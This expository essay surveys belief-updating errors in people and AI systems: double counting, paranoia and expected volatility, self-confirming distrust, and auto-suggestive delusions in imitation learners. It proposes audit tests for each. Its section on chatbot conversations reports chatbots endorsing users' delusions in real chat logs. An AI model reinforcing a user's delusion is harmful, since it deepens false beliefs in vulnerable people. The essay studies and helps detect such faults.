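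In more than ten million trials with twelve models, Kawada and Kellis found that errors a model was itself prone to make reduced its accuracy more than equally frequent random errors. But the models also gave their own initial preferences too little weight, between 0.20 and 0.65 of the proper amount on arithmetic problems. Successive messages had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Models therefore often defer too readily to an answer they are given, rather than simply amplifying what they already believe. This deference is dangerous if the answer is their own mistake, repeated back to them.

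Discussion between agents can make overcounting worse. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) had groups of agents built on Qwen, Llama or Gemma debate questions. Three rounds of debate improved accuracy only a little and produced more unanimous errors than private reflection did. On questions the agents initially disagreed about, repeated debate reduced the effective number of independent voters. Under a standard formula for sources with bell-shaped errors, three sources whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth only 1.5 independent ones. An agent that rereads its own stored notes may overcount evidence in the same way over a longer period.

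### Echoes between a person and a chatbot

Suppose a person's evidence gives a false idea log-odds of 1, and they describe the idea to a chatbot that has no opinion, so its log-odds are 0. If each adds the other's stated log-odds to their own, the chatbot's first reply raises the person's log-odds from 1 to 2. Its second reply raises them to 5, or 99 percent confidence, although neither has learned anything about the world since the conversation began.

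*Technological folie à deux* (2025) takes its name from the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. In 300 simulated conversations, paranoia in the user increased paranoia in the chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, and vice versa. The users were simulated, so the results show how the chatbot adapts but not how people respond.

Beasley (2026), in *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*, models shared delusions between people. Isolation leaves them with little outside information, so each gives more weight to the other. Beasley predicts that after separation the second person will recover quickly if they had only shifted their attention to their partner, and slowly if they had learned new expectations. Nobody has tested this prediction clinically. When someone starts a new conversation with a chatbot that has no memory, the chatbot loses the earlier exchange,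 but the person keeps their beliefs.

The best evidence from real conversations comes from *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 390,447 messages from chat logs donated by 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a mystical scientific breakthrough. Most came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

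Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion:

log-odds = speaker's baseline + influence of the other speaker + influence of the speaker's own earlier messages

Each delusional message adds to these influences, which then fade by a fixed fraction per turn. The effects accumulate if new delusional messages arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. The table gives the estimates for all four routes. The average strength and the rate of fading determine the multiplier for the next message.

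| Route | Strength | Odds of a delusional next message | Half-life, turns | Average influence, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | × 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | × 1.7 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person to self | 1.01 | × 2.1 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | × 2.6 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

People had a stronger immediate effect on chatbots than chatbots had on them, but the chatbots' effect lasted longer. The raw estimates exaggerate the difference in immediate strength, because most of a person's influence fades before the chatbot's next message. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average influence. Removing the chatbot's influence on the person made the statistical model fit much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom).

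This supports mutual influence but does not prove it. Mehta and colleagues did not run an experiment because they considered it unethical, so they could show only that one party's messages help to predict the other's. A long conversation about a sentient chatbot could produce delusional messages on both sides simply because the topic stays the same. The labels are also noisy. Human raters disagreed with the labelling model on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. The model read each message together with the previous three, which could have made neighbouring labels more alike. Even if the influence is real, the study doesn't show that users took the chatbot's agreement for independent evidence. They may have found new arguments persuasive, or felt encouraged to talk more openly about what they already believed.

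### The restatement test

An auditor can test for double counting more directly by asking a learner how probable a claim is, presenting the learner's own argument reworded and labelled as a restatement, and then asking again. The learner's confidence should not rise, because the restatement carries no new information.

The test needs two controls, each run from the same starting point. In one, the learner reads an unrelated passage of equal length, because simply asking twice may change the answer. In the other, it receives a genuinely independent report of known reliability. Measuring every change in log-odds gives a score:

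double counting = (restatement change − unrelated change) / (independent change − unrelated change)

A score of 0 means that the learner ignores the repetition, and 1 means that it treats the restatement as fresh evidence. Suppose confidence starts at 73 percent and moves to 75 after the unrelated passage, 82 after the restatement and 88 after the independent report. The score is about 0.47, so the learner gives its own restatement nearly half the weight of the independent report. The score means little if the independent report hardly changes the answer, because the learner may be ignoring all evidence.

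Repetitive wording can cause a false alarm. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that empty repetitions such as "step step" are associated with higher confidence in several models. A model might therefore become more confident after any repetitive text, without mistaking it for evidence. To rule this out, the unrelated passage should be as repetitive as the restatement. A false alarm also occurs if the restatement adds information, for instance by clearing up a misunderstanding of the question. Two reports from one source may also differ enough to justify some extra weight, as in the middle rows of the table from Shao and colleagues.

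The auditor should measure the learner's confidence rather than whether it noticed the repetition. Kawada and Kellis found that models which had correctly rejected an answer to a logic problem still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when it came from outside, so a model might well recognise repeated evidence and still be swayed by it. To test a chatbot, the auditor can have a simulated user repeat a claim in new words and track the chatbot's confidence. Researchers could test real users in the same way by having the chatbot repeat each person's answers to harmless quiz questions back to them.

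## Paranoia and the expectation of change in card games

A surprising event can be a fluke, or it can mean that the world has changed. A punctual friend who arrives late once probably missed a bus, but one who is late every day for a week may have a new job. How soon someone should conclude that things have changed depends on volatility, which is how often the hidden rules of an environment change. Several researchers suspect that people with paranoia expect too much volatility, and that this might lead them to start seeing friends as enemies.

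### The three-deck game

*Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with a card game. On each of 160 turns, the player picks one of three decks and either wins 100 points or loses 50. The best deck wins 90 percent of the time, the middle one 50 percent and the worst 10 percent. The player knows that the best deck may change, but not when. After the player has picked the best deck on nine of ten consecutive turns, the decks swap odds, which is called a reversal. Halfway through the game, the odds change without warning to 80, 40 and 20 percent, which makes bad luck harder to distinguish from a bad deck.

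The main measure is how often players abandon a deck that has just won. Most people rarely do this, and players who do it frequently tend to score worse.

Because reversals depend on good play, players partly control how much change they see. In the laboratory, the more paranoid players triggered an average of 2.5 reversals, compared with 4.8 for the less paranoid players. The more paranoid players therefore saw less change, even if they expected more.

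Nobody can observe a player's expectations directly, so researchers infer them from the player's choices using a model called the hierarchical Gaussian filter. It has three levels. The first registers wins and losses, the second estimates how often each deck wins, and the third estimates how fast those odds are changing. Weber, Waade and colleagues (2023), in *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, give the rule that connects the upper two levels:

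variance of change = exp(κ × volatility + ω)

Volatility here means the third level's current estimate. The parameter κ sets how strongly that estimate affects the level below, and ω sets how much change the learner expects regardless of the estimate. If κ is 0.5, raising volatility by 1 multiplies the expected variance of change by about 1.6.

Researchers then look for the settings that make a player's actual choices most probable. The two that matter most for paranoia are expected volatility, which is the player's estimate before the first card, and how quickly the player revises that estimate during the game.

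### How expected change sets the learning rate

A simpler model, the Kalman filter, shows why the expectation matters. In the earlier thermometer example, the true temperature stayed the same. Suppose it now drifts randomly between readings. The learner's belief loses some precision each time, because the temperature may have moved, and gains some from the next reading. Eventually the losses and gains balance, and the learning rate settles at:

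learning rate = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

q = variance of change between readings / variance of observation noise

If the variance of change is 1 percent of the noise variance, the learning rate is about 0.10, and the last five readings determine 39 percent of the current estimate. If the two variances are equal, the learning rate is about 0.62, and the last five readings determine 99 percent of the estimate.

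If the true ratio is 1 percent but the learner believes that the variances are equal, its average squared error will be nearly five times the best achievable. The opposite mistake is worse in this example, because a learner that expects a ratio of 1 percent when the variances are equal has more than seven times the best achievable error. Expecting a lot of change is therefore reasonable in some environments. This expectation also weakens the prior before every observation, so it could be one source of the weak priors in the canonical account of delusions.

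### What the games found

Three later studies used the same game: Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024), *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*; Suthaharan, Castiello and colleagues (2026), *Self-Reflection Protects Behavior from Volatile Beliefs Linked to Paranoia*; and Freeland, Suthaharan and colleagues (2026), *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating*. The table compares people with high and low paranoia scores. The effect size d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same.

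| Study | People (high paranoia) | Switching after a win | Expected volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues, laboratory | 32 (11) | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.012) |
| Reed and colleagues, online | 307 (73) | Higher (p = 0.008 and 0.002 in the two halves) | No significant difference (p = 0.108) |
| Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues | 452 (65) | Higher (3% of the variation) | No significant difference |
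| Suthaharan and colleagues | 486 (99) | Higher (d = 1.09) | Higher (d = 0.63) |
| Freeland and colleagues | 403 (154) | Higher (p = 0.015) | Higher (p = 0.028) |

Paranoia is linked fairly consistently with switching, but less consistently with expected volatility. Reed and colleagues ran four versions of the game online, and expected volatility differed clearly only in the version that became harder halfway through. The two 2026 studies reanalyse data that the same laboratory collected online in 2020, during the pandemic, so they are not new replications.

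The effect does not seem to require a social setting. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* reports no difference in beliefs between 831 people who played with cards and 707 who chose between human-looking partners. Reed and colleagues also reanalysed data from rats given methamphetamine, which can cause paranoia in people. The rats switched more after rewards and, according to the model, expected more volatility. Unlike the paranoid players, they also stuck more often with options that had just failed.

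High expected volatility may not be specific to paranoia. Freeland and colleagues compared paranoia with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and the two had a correlation of 0.63 in their sample. When they split people into groups, paranoia predicted expected volatility and OCD alone did not. But when they used the full range of scores and adjusted for the other variables, the probability of a positive link with expected volatility was 0.99 for OCD and 0.57 for paranoia.

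In that analysis, slow revision of the volatility estimate distinguished paranoia, while OCD was associated with slow revision of beliefs about the decks themselves. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues also found that only the speed of revising volatility differed with paranoia, although their text describes it as slower and a figure caption describes the setting as higher. The model estimates this setting least accurately. When Freeland and colleagues simulated players with known settings, the estimated and true values correlated at only 0.45 for this setting, compared with at least 0.74 for the others.

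Slow revision might explain how an unstable learner can have a fixed belief. Its opinions about each deck could change constantly while it remains convinced that everything is changing. That conviction is still very different from a fixed belief about a particular persecutor.

Suthaharan and colleagues asked whether reflection stops people from acting on an expectation of change. After the game, players described their strategies in writing, and GPT-4 scored how well they had understood and evaluated their own reasoning. Its scores correlated at 0.81 with human raters' scores on a sample of about 50 answers. People with high paranoia scored lower (d = 0.73). As expected volatility went from low to high, switching after a win rose by 22 percentage points among people with low reflection scores and by 7 points among those with high scores.

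The overall test for an interaction was not significant (p = 0.123), although the apparent protective effect is large. The published confidence interval for the 15-point difference is 6.6 to 13.4 points, which does not contain the estimate. The players also wrote their answers after the game, so someone who had switched erratically may simply have had less of a strategy to describe.

Most of these participants were members of the public who filled in questionnaires. *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis* (Hauke, Wobmann and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 patients in a first psychotic episode, 19 people at high risk and 19 healthy controls. Participants predicted a lottery with help from an adviser whose intentions changed over time. The patients' choices fitted a model in which expected volatility drifts towards a level specific to each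 person, while the controls' choices fitted a model without this drift. The level was higher in patients and correlated with how often people had paranoid thoughts, but neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Faster learning or noisier choices

Expecting change should make people switch mainly after a loss. Suppose a player knows which deck is best, and a reversal would make it the middle or worst deck with equal probability. A player who expects a reversal about every 40 turns should put the chance that one has happened at 15 percent after one loss. A player who expects one every four turns should put it at 70 percent. But if the second player wins, the chance falls from 25 to 10 percent, so staying with the same deck is still the best choice.

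A high learning rate therefore does not explain switching after a win very well. More likely, the player's choices have become more random. The filter in these studies makes choices noisier when the player expects more volatility, so someone who switches at random, for whatever reason, can look like someone who expects change. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis*, a review, lists several other possible reasons for noisy choices, including deliberate exploration, imprecise learning and a model that does not describe what the person is doing.

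*The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* supports the distinction between learning and choosing. In its preregistered analysis, more paranoid people switched cards more often after wins, but only after a reversal. When asked directly which card was best, they were no less accurate than others. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues gave their participants a second task, which was to learn which foods cause an allergy. Participants with high paranoia had lower learning rates on it than the rest.

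Experiments that change people's expectations give better evidence about cause. In *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior* (Bleser, Fink and colleagues, 2026), 32 healthy people used a tone to predict where a target would appear. Before each block of 80 trials, they read that the rule would stay the same or that it would change once, and half of these messages were false. In stable blocks, people who wrongly expected a change switched more, made noisier choices and were less accurate, even though participants could usually tell by the end of a block whether the message had been false (87 percent correct).

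People who wrongly expected stability did learn more slowly when the rule changed. In another version of the task, where participants responded only after the target appeared, the messages had no effect on learning rates. Bleser and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jedlovszky, Corlett and Yon in which expecting more volatility increased switching and choice noise but did not change learning rates. Expecting change can evidently make healthy people choose erratically, but these experiments did not test whether it causes paranoia.

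### A trial of therapy

If high expected volatility helps to sustain delusions, it should fall when the delusions improve. Sheffield, Sloan and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Expectations of Volatility Following Psychotherapy for Delusions*, tested this in 62 patients with severe, persistent persecutory delusions. They randomly assigned 32 to cognitive behavioural therapy and 30 to befriending, in which a therapist chats and does activities with the patient, keeping to neutral topics. The patients played the three-deck game before and after eight weeks of treatment, but 12 provided no data at the end.

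Expected volatility fell across the two therapy groups (d = 0.52, 95% CI 0.15 to 0.90), and delusion severity fell much more (d = 1.50). Neither decrease differed between the therapies (p = 0.80 for expected volatility).

Lower expected volatility was associated with lower scores on a general scale of psychotic symptoms (d = 0.65), but not significantly with scores on the scale that measured the particular delusion under treatment (d = 0.26, p = 0.18). An exploratory analysis linked expected volatility to the general scale's items on delusions but not to its item on suspiciousness or persecution, which is surprising for a proposed mechanism of paranoia. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that lower expected volatility may reflect a general loosening of delusional thinking.

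The two treatment groups did not differ, so random assignment cannot show that either therapy caused the improvement. Both therapies may have worked, since befriending could show a suspicious person that company is safe. But the patients might also have improved without either, because people who enter a trial when their symptoms are severe often get better with time. A comparison group of 27 healthy people showed no change over eight weeks, which makes practice at the game a less likely explanation. Because they were healthy, their results do not rule out natural recovery in the patients.

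Even if therapy did lower expected volatility, feeling better could have caused the drop. A stronger trial would directly teach one group to expect less change, show that their expected volatility fell more than another group's, and then check whether their delusions also improved more.

### A machine that mistakes noise for change

A machine with the same fault would treat noise as change and discard what it knew, so a little recent data could easily mislead it. Suppose an agent estimates a supplier's reliability from weekly delivery records. Three bad weeks in a row move its estimate 26 percent of the way to the new level if its learning rate is 0.10, but 94 percent of the way if the rate is 0.62, however many years of good deliveries came before. The bad weeks could be due to chance, sabotage or errors in the agent's own notes.

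The belief drifts here but doesn't get stuck, because three good weeks would restore the estimate just as quickly. The drift lasts only if the misleading data keep coming, or if the agent acts on its mistake in a way that stops good data from arriving. Some continually trained networks have the opposite problem and lose the ability to learn.

The experiments on paranoia tested people and rats, and only their simulations involved artificial learners. When Hauke and colleagues raised the level towards which a simulated learner's volatility estimate drifted, the learner followed noisy inputs more closely. Suthaharan and colleagues made simulated players switch more after wins by changing only the players' expected volatility. These simulations show that software can have the fault, but both programs were models of human players, so they are not evidence that deployed adaptive or continually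 trained agents behave this way.

One safeguard is to keep some old data in every round of training, as Alam and colleagues did with the original human labels in their malware detector. However, this makes the agent slower to adapt when the world really does change.

### The learning-rate test

An auditor can look for this fault by comparing a learner's actual learning rate with the best one for its environment. The auditor generates a sequence of readings with known amounts of noise and change, asks for the learner's estimate before and after each reading, and divides the shift in the estimate by the prediction error. Large prediction errors give the most reliable figures, because dividing by a tiny one magnifies any rounding. Asking for estimates avoids the main weakness of the card games, where researchers had to infer learning from choices that might have been random.

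The auditor should vary noise and change separately. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* explains that recent outcomes should count for more when volatility is high and for less when noise is high. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* used a suitable design with 80 people, who each completed four blocks that combined low or high noise with three or seven reversals. For a gradually drifting quantity, the Kalman formula gives these best rates:

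| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change variance 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Change variance 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

A learner that mistakes noise for change will raise its learning rate as noise increases, when it should lower it. Raising the rate when the environment becomes more volatile, however, is not a sign of a fault. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, people's average learning rate rose from 0.39 with no volatility to 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility.

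A high learning rate can also come from overrating the evidence, as in the thermometer example. A long sequence with no change distinguishes this fault from expecting too much change. A learner that expects no change but overrates each reading still becomes more certain as readings accumulate, so its learning rate falls to about 0.01 by the hundredth reading. A learner that expects as much change as noise still has a rate of 0.62 at that point.

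The Kalman formula does not suit environments that change in sudden jumps, like the card game. In such environments, the best response is to change little after a small surprise, and perhaps to start again after a large or repeated one. The auditor can calculate the best response from the known odds of a reversal, as in the example of the two players. Every learner should receive the same fixed sequence, whatever the environment.

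## A simulated agent whose distrust confirms itself

A belief can also last because the believer keeps acting on it. In *Everything is connected*, Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and still becomes convinced that honest advisers are lying. They wanted to explain how a brain with an unusually uncertain model of the world, as researchers suspect in schizophrenia, could produce very certain beliefs. They propose that the brain also models its own actions, including mental ones such as deciding to be on guard, and that confidence in an action can then turn into confidence about the world.

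### The card game

On each of 250 trials, the agent guesses whether a card is blue or green after an adviser recommends a colour. A trustworthy adviser is right 90 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one is wrong 90 percent of the time. The agent then learns whether its guess was correct, from which it should also be able to infer whether the adviser was trustworthy. Each trial in effect brings a new adviser, so the agent doesn't keep track of anyone's reputation. In some simulations the advisers are trustworthy throughout. In others they start out untrustworthy and are trustworthy for half of the trials.

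The agent chooses a policy, which combines a colour with a decision to trust or distrust the adviser. That decision doesn't affect the real adviser, but in the agent's model, the adviser becomes trustworthy if the agent trusts them and untrustworthy if the agent distrusts them.

This assumption is sometimes true in everyday life, since people treated with suspicion may become unfriendly. In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, Fisher and Hohwy (2024) describe how agents in active inference can shape the world to fit their expectations. They add that reality limits this, because someone who expects a cup of coffee will stay disappointed if there is no coffee. Reality limits distrust less, since a person can distrust others entirely in their head.

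### From habit to belief

The agent gives each policy a probability proportional to this score:

score = habit × exp(−F − γ × G)

F measures how badly the policy fits what the agent has observed so far. G measures how badly the agent expects the policy to turn out, considering both the information it would bring and the outcomes the agent prefers. The number γ is the agent's confidence in its policies, and a high γ makes it favour the most promising one more strongly. (Adams and colleagues print the formula without the habit term and describe habit separately, as a prior over policies.)

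Habit is a running count for each policy that rises by one every time the agent uses that policy, whatever the outcome. Suppose there are only two policies, trust and distrust, and both counts start at 2. After 36 decisions to distrust and 4 to trust, the counts are 38 and 6, so habit alone gives distrust a probability of 86 percent. If both counts had started at 600, that probability would be 51 percent. Adams and colleagues call the starting count "habit resistance".

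The agent's habits affect its beliefs through one further step:

belief about the adviser = sum over policies of (belief under that policy × probability of the policy)

In the agent's model, a distrusted adviser is always untrustworthy. An agent that gives distrust a probability of 86 percent therefore also gives an 86 percent probability that the next adviser will be untrustworthy.

Feedback can still correct this expectation if the agent considers it reliable enough. If the agent thinks feedback is right 90 percent of the time, a result that points to an honest adviser multiplies the odds of honesty by 9. At 75 percent, the same result multiplies them by only 3. An agent that expects one adviser in four to be trustworthy starts with odds of 1 to 3, so at 75 percent reliability the result only makes the odds even. With any lower expectation, the agent concludes that an honest adviser lied.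 This calculation simplifies the full model, but it matches one of the simulations, in which the agent began to make such mistakes around trial 40, when its expectation fell below 25 percent.

Some versions of the agent also have feelings. Trusting makes calm twice as likely as anger, and distrusting does the reverse. An agent in a negative mood expects to be angry, although it doesn't enjoy anger, and so it leans towards distrust. The table shows five individual simulations in which the advisers changed from untrustworthy to trustworthy halfway through, so a belief fixed at either extreme would be wrong on about half of the trials.

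| Assumed reliability of feedback | Forms habits easily | Mood | False beliefs about advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | None | None |
| 0.75 | Yes | None | 41.2% of trials, mostly uncertain |
| 0.6 | No | None | None |
| 0.9 | Yes | Slightly negative | None |
| 0.75 | Yes | Slightly negative | 45.2% of trials, almost certain |

The last agent went on distrusting its advisers through 125 trials of mostly honest advice. It was in a basin of attraction, a range of states from which a system returns to the same resting point. Believing that advisers are dishonest leads the agent to distrust them, which strengthens its habit of distrust, and the habit then supports the belief. Distrust also produces the anger that the agent's mood leads it to expect. When events go as the agent's favoured policy predicted, γ rises, so the agent chooses that policy even more consistently.

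None of these influences is a defect in itself. When the advisers were trustworthy throughout, an agent that formed habits guessed 72 percent of the cards correctly, compared with 53.6 percent for one that did not.

### How often delusions developed

Adams and colleagues then ran 972 agents in each of several conditions, with settings drawn from a wide range. They counted an agent as deluded if its beliefs about the advisers were often false, confident and persistent. With changing advisers, more than 33 percent of its beliefs had to be false. More than 66 percent of those false beliefs had to be held with more than 80 percent confidence, and more than 66 percent had to be followed by another false belief on the next trial.

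| Advisers | Agent has feelings | Deluded agents, % |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy throughout | No | 0 |
| Trustworthy throughout | Yes | 1.3 |
| Changing | No | 1.0 |
| Changing | Yes | 3.2 |

In the last condition, 407 agents had at least one false belief, but only 31 were deluded. Agents tended to have a higher combined delusion score when feedback was less reliable (a correlation of −0.64), when they were more confident in their policies (0.48), and when their habit resistance was lower (−0.20). The strength of an agent's mood hardly mattered, but its direction determined whether the agent distrusted honest advisers (negative mood) or trusted dishonest ones (positive mood).

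Adams and colleagues stress that no change to a single setting was both necessary and sufficient for delusions. For example, agents had to doubt their feedback to develop delusions, but the agent in the table that doubted it most had no false beliefs because it formed no habits. If delusions in people also depend on combinations, this could help explain why the experiments on learning rates and volatility found such inconsistent links between delusions and any one measure.

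### A simulated drug

Antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors, and dopamine may signal γ in the brain. To simulate treatment, Adams and colleagues waited until an agent had made ten false inferences, then moved its baseline confidence in its policies halfway towards the lowest value in the range. A baseline of 1.75 fell to 1.0, while one of 0.5 fell only to 0.375. The number of deluded agents dropped from 31 to 5. The treated agents' habits stayed as strong as before, but their beliefs responded to evidence again.

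The drug did not work simply by making the agents' choices more random, since a separate setting for randomness had almost no relationship with delusions. But the simulation tested only early treatment. An agent needed at least 83 false beliefs in 250 trials to count as deluded, and every agent received the drug long before it could have reached that number. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the same change would dislodge an established delusion.

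### What the simulation can say about patients

The simulation proves that correct Bayesian calculations can produce a confident, persistent false belief. It cannot show that this happens in patients, because Adams and colleagues did not fit the model to anyone's behaviour. They also built in the assumption that distrust makes an adviser untrustworthy, and nobody has yet measured whether people with delusions assume anything similar.

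The 3.2 percent figure depends on the range of settings and on the definition, so it is not an estimate of how common delusions are. Adams and colleagues concede that the most extreme doubt about feedback in that range would probably occur only in dementia. Changing the definition's thresholds from 66 percent to 60 raises the figure to 4.6 percent, and changing them to 70 percent lowers it to 2.0.

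The model seems to contradict the canonical account, in which the brain gives too much weight to sensory evidence. Adams and colleagues reply that "likelihood" in their model covers the entire sensory hierarchy of the canonical account, so a weak prior within that hierarchy counts as weak evidence in their model. This makes the two theories compatible but harder to tell apart in an experiment.

The account predicts that people's beliefs depend more on their own choices and feelings when their delusions are more severe. Antipsychotics should mainly change how people respond to evidence about their dominant policy, and have less effect on how they respond to evidence about the alternatives. Therapy might also work partly by building new habits. Someone who visits a café every day may come to believe that it is safe because they keep choosing to go, as well as because nothing bad happens there.

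### An imitator that learns from its own guess

The agent in the card game overestimates what its decisions can do. The machine-learning "delusion" mentioned earlier is a related error, in which a program treats its own guess as an expert's choice. In 2021, when researchers were beginning to use language models as agents, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this error in *Shaking the foundations* and called it an auto-suggestive delusion.

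Suppose a prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an expert who knows where it is always walks to it. A program studies records of these walks but cannot see how the expert knew. It correctly learns that the prize is on the left whenever the expert walks left. Then the program has to walk by itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it goes left at random. If it treats this step like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

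P(prize left | walked left) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The program is now certain that the prize is on the left, although it has learned nothing. Its mistake was to condition on the step, which means to use it as evidence about whatever normally causes such a step. The prize's position caused the expert to walk left, but it had no influence on the program's choice. The program should treat its step as an intervention, an action that something other than the usual cause has set. The notation for this is "do":

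P(prize left | do(walk left)) = 0.5

The program can still learn from the effects of the step. If it arrives and finds nothing, the prize must be on the right.

In a noisier task, the consequences may not correct the mistake. *Shaking the foundations* simulates a choice between five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert in the records chooses the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the program tries one machine and loses. If it treats its choice as an intervention, as it should, the probability that this machine is the best falls from 20 to about 8 percent. If it instead conditions on its choice as if the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33 percent, because the expert's apparent recommendation outweighs the loss.

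Such a program's own choices can keep it stuck on a poor machine. In one simulation of twenty rounds, it chose the same poor machine nineteen times. It mostly chose a poor machine in two of its three published runs, whereas a program that treated its choices as interventions came to favour the best machine in all three of its runs.

This remedy would not have helped the agent in the card game. An agent that treats its decision as an intervention ignores the decision's causes but still has to predict its effects. This agent's model wrongly treats the adviser's dishonesty as an effect of distrust. A learner therefore needs a correct causal model as well as treating its own decisions as interventions.

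The delusion does not arise if the program can see everything that guided the expert. For cases where it cannot, *Shaking the foundations* proposes training in which the program acts first and the expert then reveals what they would have done in the same situation. This requires an expert who is present, because recordings cannot show what the expert would have done after a step they never took.

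### Later results on imitation

A few years later, in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues produced the delusion in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct positions in every game, while the other five had new ones each time that only the experts knew. The network learned that the lock opens once someone has set the last switches, and it expected its own guesses to work too.

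Douglas and colleagues then trained the network on its own attempts, with the failures marked. A measure of the gap between its predictions of success and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network still opened about as many locks as before (17.1 percent, up from 16.3), but it no longer predicted success for nearly every guess.

*Shaking the foundations* warns that a language model retrained on text it has added to the web will only confirm its own biases. The padlock network also learned from its own output, but its records included whether the lock had opened. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the feedback used to turn language models into assistants may reduce auto-suggestive delusions in a similar way, but they had not tested this on full-sized language models.

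Developers still train models to imitate better-informed teachers. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) describes a common method in which the teacher sees the answer or a worked solution and the student does not, and warns that this can encourage shortcuts. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), students learned to answer questions about images from a teacher that already knew which part of the image mattered. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but the students used it on only 7.1 to 58.7 percent, having learned to answer as if they had already looked. Skipping the zoom deprives the students of observations that could correct a wrong guess, although it is not in itself an auto-suggestive delusion.

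Transformers can use actions as clues to hidden states. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by pairs of simple simulated agents. The networks formed a separate internal estimate of each agent's hidden state, and replacing one of these estimates changed the network's predictions almost exactly as the theory required. This ability helps a network predict others, and it would cause an auto-suggestive delusion only if the network also applied it to its own actions.

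Larger language models do respond to their own past behaviour. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up numbers and keep a running total, then planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were also affected. In ordinary text, a writer who has made many mistakes is likely to make another, so the models may have been continuing the record they saw. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

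*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing for an auto-suggestive delusion. The researchers asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again with the first answer either visible or hidden. Showing Gemma 3 12B its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. The model changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, visibility made no significant difference.

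They suggest that the model used its answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. When its answer was visible, the model still changed it 39.2 percent of the time after contrary advice, compared with 85.0 percent when the answer was hidden. But the model had chosen these answers itself, so they also reflected whatever information it had about the cities.

### The randomised-action test

An auditor can remove that ambiguity by letting chance choose the agent's action. The auditor first tosses a coin to place a prize on the left or right, so the agent cannot know or affect where it is. A random number generator then picks the agent's step, and the auditor enters the step in the agent's record as its own. Before the agent can see the result, the auditor asks how likely it is that the prize is on the left. Over many trials, this gives a score:

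leakage = average belief in "left" after a left step − average belief in "left" after a right step

The score should be 0. A program that fully conditions on its own steps, like the imitator in the example, would score 1. As a control, the auditor should attribute the same steps to an expert who knows where the prize is, because the agent's belief ought to move then. Suppose belief in "left" averages 70 percent after the agent's own left steps and 30 percent after its right steps, compared with 90 and 10 percent after the expert's. The two scores are 0.4 and 0.8, so the agent's random steps have half as much influence as the expert's. If the expert's steps have no influence either, a score of 0 for the agent's own steps means little.

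Watching the agent choose freely would not be enough. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) explains that if a hidden process affects both an agent's actions and some irrelevant part of its surroundings, the actions can look informative about things they don't control. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) therefore counts an action as an intervention only if it is independent of the causes of whatever it sets. Rephrasing a question to the same language model fails this condition because the model's reasoning still determines the result. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the fault either, since a model can predict recorded data well while attributing an effect to the wrong cause (*Do-JEPA*, 2026).

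The agent should believe that it took the step itself. Adams and colleagues cite research in which people liked an option more after choosing it blindly, but not after a computer chose it for them. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar difference in a language model. Telling the agent that the step was random could therefore hide the fault. But an agent that finds a step in its record might reasonably assume that it had a good reason for it, just as a person might trust a note in their own handwriting. Using a coin toss that the agent could not have seen rules this out.

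If the agent's belief does move, the auditor can find out why by asking the agent whether the adviser was honest before the decision. After a forced decision to distrust an adviser, an agent like the one in the card game should expect dishonesty from then on, but it has no reason to revise its belief about the adviser's earlier honesty. An agent that treats its decision as evidence about the adviser would revise that belief too.

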